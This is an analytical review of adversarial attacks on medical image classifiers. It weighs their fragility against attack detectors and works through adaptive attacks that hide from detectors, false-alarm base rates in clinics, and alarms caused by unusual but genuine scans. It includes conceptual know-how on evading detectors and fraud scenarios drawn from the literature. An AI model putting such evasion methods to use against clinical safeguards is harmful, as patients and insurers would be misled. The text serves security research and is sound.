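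Ma and colleagues found that BIM and PGD, with a budget of 1/255, cut accuracy on retinal photographs from 91.03% to 0%, and that strong attacks usually succeeded on all three kinds of medical image with even less. For comparison, they cite a figure from another paper that attacks on natural images often need more than 8/255, but that figure is for targeted attacks and their own were untargeted. A targeted attack on an ImageNet network has to produce one particular answer out of a thousand, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 999 wrong ones, so the true gap is probably smaller than eightfold. There does seem to be a gap, since Konz and Mazurowski also found medical models more vulnerable overall when they matched image size, number of classes and architecture.

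Later papers often treat the claim as settled. Dong and colleagues write that several studies have shown that medical images suffer more severe attacks than natural images, and *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) repeats the 2019 result without mentioning the mismatch between targeted and untargeted attacks. These statements all concern a network used alone. If a clinic also runs a detector, an attacker has to both change the diagnosis and evade detection.

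### How much a detector offsets the fragility

The natural measure for such a clinic is the undetected success rate, the share of all attempts that change the diagnosis without raising an alarm:

$$U = S\,(1 - T)$$

$S$ is the share of attempts that change the diagnosis, and $T$ is the share of those successful attacks that the detector catches. Yao and colleagues scored their detectors only on attacks that had fooled the network, so the two numbers can be multiplied. The table gives $U$, in percent, for PGD with a budget of 1/256 when the detector wrongly flags 10% of clean images. Yao and colleagues report $S$ only for the adaptive attacks, so the figures for standard attacks are upper limits that assume every attempt changed the diagnosis.

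| Detector | Retinal, standard attack | Retinal, adaptive attack | Chest, standard attack | Chest, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.4 | 86.4 | 0 | 45.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 0 | 99.5 | 0 | 90.9 |
| LID | 1.4 | 64.2 | 0 | 89.5 |
| SVM on features | 0.5 | 99.5 | 0 | 90.9 |
| Neural network on features | 0 | 91.3 | 0 | 90.9 |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 90.9 | 99.5 | 77.3 | 90.9 |

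Against standard attacks, every detector except Bayesian uncertainty almost completely offsets the fragility of medical networks. Detection can even reverse which network is more vulnerable, the medical one or the natural-image one. On CIFAR-10, kernel density had an AUC of 76.4% against BIM with perturbations of up to 8/256. A detector with that AUC can catch at most 85% of attacks at a 10% false alarm rate, because it catches at least as many at every higher false alarm rate, which makes the AUC at least 0.9 times the share caught. About 95% of these attacks fool the CIFAR-10 network, so at least 14% of attempts succeed undetected. On chest X-rays, practically none do. By this measure the CIFAR-10 network is more vulnerable, although an attacker needs perturbations about sixteen times as large to fool it.

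An attacker who plans for the detector removes most of this protection. With the kernel density detector on retinal photographs, the share of attacks that succeed undetected rises from at most 1.4% to about 86%. Even if only one attacker in ten plans for the detector, about 10% of all attempts succeed undetected (0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 86.4), and most of those come from the attackers who planned for it.

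How much a detector offsets the vulnerability of medical models depends on who is attacking. Finlayson and colleagues imagine attackers such as a dermatologist who wants an insurer to approve unnecessary surgery, a company that wants its drug trial to succeed, and an insurer that wants to pay for fewer operations. All of them have money at stake and could try repeatedly, so they would have good reason to plan for a detector. They wouldn't need to invent a way to evade it, because Yao and colleagues have published code for doing so.

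Finlayson and colleagues also expect attackers to choose borderline cases, on which even specialists disagree, because a human reviewer couldn't tell that the network's answer was wrong. Borderline images probably need smaller perturbations too, and Joel and colleagues found that small perturbations were the hardest to detect. The detection studies average over easy and borderline images, so the detection rates they report may be higher than the rates for the images attackers would choose.

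A detector that needs retraining for every new attack would also be hard to keep up to date in hospitals, where software changes slowly. According to Finlayson and colleagues, most hospitals in 2013 were still using a set of disease codes published in 1978, and switching to its successor may have cost large health centres up to $20 million each.

An attacker who wants to disrupt a clinic could also submit standard attacks precisely because detectors catch them, forcing staff to deal with the alarms. This disruption is better for patients than a wrong diagnosis, but it is still a harm, and the undetected success rate doesn't count it.

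### One cause for both findings

The fragility of medical models and the detectability of attacks on them may both come from features that a small perturbation can move a long way, so it may be wrong to weigh one against the other. This sensitivity would also help a careful attacker hide. Yao and colleagues therefore call it a "double-edged sword".

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) show where some of this sensitivity comes from. A nonrobust feature is a pattern that helps a network classify clean images, but a tiny perturbation can make it indicate a different class. To isolate such patterns, they attacked the training images of several small medical datasets, with a randomly chosen target class for each image. They then labelled each attacked image with its target class and trained a new network on these images. To a radiologist,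 this training set would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels.

The new network still classified clean images far better than chance. Its balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, was 81.62% on chest X-rays (chance is 50%) and 59.24% on a nine-class tissue image set (chance is 11%). The patterns added by the attacks were the only systematic connection between the training images and their labels, so those patterns must also occur in clean images and help to diagnose them.

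A network that uses such patterns is very fragile. Attacks with a budget of 4/255 reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to 0.04% or less, while adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%. But adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%. If fragility comes from useful patterns, choosing a smaller network won't simply remove it, though Ma and colleagues' explanation might suggest it would. Earlier work found these patterns in natural images too, so this study doesn't show that medical networks rely on them more than other networks do. The study also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

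If easily moved features explain both findings, detection performance should fall more on medical images than on natural ones when the attacker adapts. Yao and colleagues compared BIM attacks with and without the feature-hiding constraint, which allows a rough test. The figures are AUCs in percent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 8/256 | CIFAR-10, 16/256 | Chest X-rays, 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 76.4 → 30.1 | 87.5 → 24.0 | 100 → 71.3 |
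| Mahalanobis | 91.4 → 82.7 | 99.0 → 76.4 | 100 → 0.0 |
| LID | 80.8 → 58.7 | 90.3 → 54.1 | 100 → 48.6 |
| SVM on features | 96.9 → 87.9 | 99.0 → 85.8 | 100 → 16.7 |
| Neural network on features | 99.8 → 87.3 | 100 → 80.7 | 100 → 31.8 |

Four of the five detectors lose much more on the X-rays than on CIFAR-10, even though the attack budget is smaller on the X-rays. The Mahalanobis detector loses 8.7 or 22.6 points on CIFAR-10 and all 100 on the X-rays. This is fairly good evidence that an attacker can move the medical network's features further than the CIFAR-10 network's.

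It is weaker evidence that the X-rays are harder to defend when the defender responds to the attack. If the defender reverses a detector's decision rule wherever its AUC is below 50%, the Mahalanobis detector scores 100% on the X-rays and 76.4% on CIFAR-10 at 16/256. For kernel density, LID and the SVM, each detector's scores on the two datasets are within five points of each other. Only the neural network does clearly worse on the X-rays (68.2% against 80.7%). An attacker could then adapt again.

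Kernel density is the exception, perhaps partly because it measures something different from the Mahalanobis detector. Yao and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector uses a single centre for all the clean images, which in a two-class network could lie in the gap between the healthy and diseased images. Suppose healthy images cluster around −2 on some feature and diseased images around +2. An attacked image at +0.5 is nearer to the overall centre than almost any clean image, but it has few diseased neighbours. The Mahalanobis detector would score it as extremely normal, while kernel density would still flag it as suspicious. This difference could explain the X-ray results, but not the fall to 30.1% on CIFAR-10.

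The comparison also leaves out how often the adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 changed the network's answer, and the two datasets still differ in image size and number of classes.

A test within one medical dataset would avoid those differences. For example, shrinking the brain scans made Yao and colleagues' network more robust. If the two findings share a cause, standard attacks on the shrunken scans should be harder to detect, and adaptive attacks should evade detection less easily. Yao and colleagues don't report running the detectors on them.

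### Whether standard attacks are a fair test of vulnerability

Ma and colleagues instead conclude from their detection results that attacks borrowed from natural-image research are not really "adversarial" in a pathological sense, and that researchers should be careful about using them to evaluate medical networks. If the attacked images have features unlike those of any real patient, such a test might measure only how a network behaves on images that would never appear in a clinic or would be easy to filter out.

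The pathological standard is too strict if taken literally, because no adversarial example changes what the picture shows. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an attack makes a model label it a dog. The work by Mouton and colleagues also suggests that attacks partly exploit patterns that help with diagnosis, even if no doctor would recognise them.

The warning makes more sense as advice about measurement. An accuracy of 0% under PGD shows how a network behaves without a detector, against an attacker who doesn't expect one. It overstates the risk to a clinic whose detector faces only standard attacks. But the fragility doesn't depend on abnormal features, because adaptive attacks that kept the features close to normal still changed almost every retinal diagnosis.

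Ma and colleagues also expect attacks to have very limited impact when medical experts are involved, because the perturbation is invisible and the expert still sees the original lesion. That is right if the expert reads every image independently, but it is less reassuring for systems that work without a clinician. Finlayson and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system in April 2018.

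A broader objection is that the worst case is the wrong thing to measure. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes measuring how likely a realistic disturbance is to change the diagnosis, instead of whether any disturbance can. The two measures can give very different results. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report that the network almost always kept its diagnosis when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to clean scans. Their FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks changed the diagnosis without changing any pixel by more than 0.01.

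The probabilistic measure suits a clinic that worries about blur and poor exposure, but not one that worries about fraud, because a fraudster doesn't choose perturbations at random. Still, at least some of the fragility that standard attacks reveal would matter even in a hospital that was never attacked. Mouton and colleagues also tested their networks on images with altered contrast, noise, blur or compression. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on these images from 27.72% to 60.90% for retinal scans and from 24.89% to 45.78% for tissue images, but it didn't help with chest X-rays.

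### What an alarm would mean in a clinic

A detector's catch rate doesn't tell a clinic how seriously to take an alarm. That depends mostly on how rare attacks are. Suppose a clinic processes 10,000 scans, of which five are attacked, and its detector catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 3% of clean scans. These rates are realistic for standard attacks, since Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report 98.3% and 2.8% for PGD on brain MRI scans with a ResNet. The detector would flag about 4.9 of the attacked scans and about 300 of the 9,995 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is then

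$$\frac{5 \times 0.98}{5 \times 0.98 + 9{,}995 \times 0.03} = \frac{4.9}{304.75} \approx 1.6\%$$

Raising the catch rate to 100% would barely change this figure. For half of the alarms to be real, the clinic would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05%, or five false alarms in 10,000 scans. Most of the medical studies couldn't measure a rate that low. Yao and colleagues tested their detectors on about 320 clean X-rays, so one false alarm would mean a rate of about 0.3%.

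The figure of five attacks in 10,000 scans is only an illustration, and the true number may be much lower. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre where two of the *Science* article's authors worked, said that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". If nobody attacks a clinic, all the alarms its detector raises will be false.

Alarms are more informative when a clinic or insurer counts them by source. At a 3% false alarm rate, 100 clean scans from one practice should trigger about three alarms, and would trigger ten or more only about once in a thousand such batches. If the practice had altered 20 of the scans with a standard attack, the expected number of alarms would be about 22. An insurer looking for a persistent fraudster could therefore use a detector that is nearly useless for judging a single scan.

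Adaptive attacks defeat this approach as well. With its threshold set to flag 10% of clean images, kernel density flagged only 13.2% of the successful hidden attacks on retinal photographs. If a practice altered all 100 of its photographs, the expected number of alarms would rise only from 10 to about 13, which is well within the range of chance.

### Alarms caused by unusual but genuine images

These calculations assume that false alarms occur at random among clean scans and that the clinic's scans resemble those used to set the threshold. Both assumptions will probably fail for detectors that look for unusual features, because a scan can be out-of-distribution for many reasons other than an attack.

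Researchers already use the same measurements to find such images. *FRODO* (2019) applies Mahalanobis distance to the features of a network trained on frontal chest X-rays, to reject X-rays taken from the side and images that aren't chest X-rays. It assumes that a homogeneous set of X-rays produces features with a specific distribution, and that other images fall some distance away. Attacks on medical images are thought to stand out for almost the same reason, so a large distance alone can't show that somebody has tampered with an image.

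Yao and colleagues use their own feature-hiding method to demonstrate the overlap. The constraint that hides an attack measures how far an image's features lie from those of clean images, so it can also serve as an outlier score. They inserted synthetic "lesions", made from distorted ellipses filled with filtered noise, at random positions in clean images. The score separated these images from unaltered ones with AUCs from 84.9%, for retinal photographs with one medium lesion, to 99.7%, for chest X-rays with three large lesions. With an AUC of 99.7%, the score must flag at least 97% of those altered X-rays at a 10% false alarm rate.

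The network usually diagnosed these images correctly. The lesions caused errors in 0.2% to 10% of cases, depending on their size and number, and Yao and colleagues excluded those cases from the AUCs. A clinic using this score to detect attacks would therefore get alarms on many scans that were neither adversarial nor misdiagnosed. Yao and colleagues used synthetic lesions because real examples of unusual anatomy or unseen disease are hard to collect. Real lesions might produce fewer alarms, since they don't appear at random positions and similar ones may be in the training data.

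Scanners can cause the same problem. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) compares methods for detecting changes in a hospital's images. On a collection of mammograms, with 250 test exams, methods that used features from trained networks detected at least 80% of changes in how the images were acquired, compared with 25% for a method that used only the diagnostic network's output. On chest X-rays, the output-based method missed nearly all changes in the proportion of men and women, while most feature-based methods did substantially better. Features evidently contain information about the equipment and the patient as well as the disease.

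These tests compare groups of images. A change that is obvious across 250 exams may be too small to make any single scan look strange, but it can still increase false alarms. Suppose suspicion scores follow a normal distribution and a new scanner raises them all by 0.3 standard deviations. The average over 250 scans would move by more than four standard errors, which is easy to notice. Most individual scans would still look normal, but a threshold set for 3% false alarms would now produce about 5.7%. The clinic with 10,000 scans would have about 570 false alarms instead of 300, and an insurer counting alarms by practice might mistake the new scanner for fraud.

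False alarms could also be more common for some patients than others, for example for women if most of the clean images used to build the detector came from men. This is an inference from the results on dataset changes, and the main medical detection studies give false alarm rates only for whole test sets.

It may be possible to tell attacks from artefacts. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) found that the best layer for detecting an unusual medical image depends on what is unusual about it. If attacks and artefacts disturb different layers, the pattern across layers might identify the cause, at least until an attacker learns to imitate an artefact. For natural images, *USAD* reports near-perfect separation between PGD attacks and a harmless change, a newer set of clean photographs collected to resemble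 CIFAR-10. However, that result came from judging images in batches of 50, and a clinic would usually have to judge a single scan.

If a doctor reads every flagged scan, an alarm is useful even when nobody has tampered with the image, because, as *AdverX-Ray* (2025) points out, networks often do badly on images from unfamiliar machines. For about 300 extra readings in 10,000, the clinic gets some protection against both attacks and ordinary failures. However, an alarm is far too weak to serve as evidence of fraud.

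Better evidence of tampering could come from outside the network. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices could store a hash of every picture as soon as they take it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel almost always changes the code. Comparing hashes would expose adaptive attacks as easily as standard ones, and it wouldn't flag a picture just because it came from an unusual patient or a new scanner. But legitimate processing, such as compression, also changes the code, and hospitals would have to agree on a common system. Hashing also can't expose an attack made before the device takes the picture, such as a patterned sticker on the camera lens.
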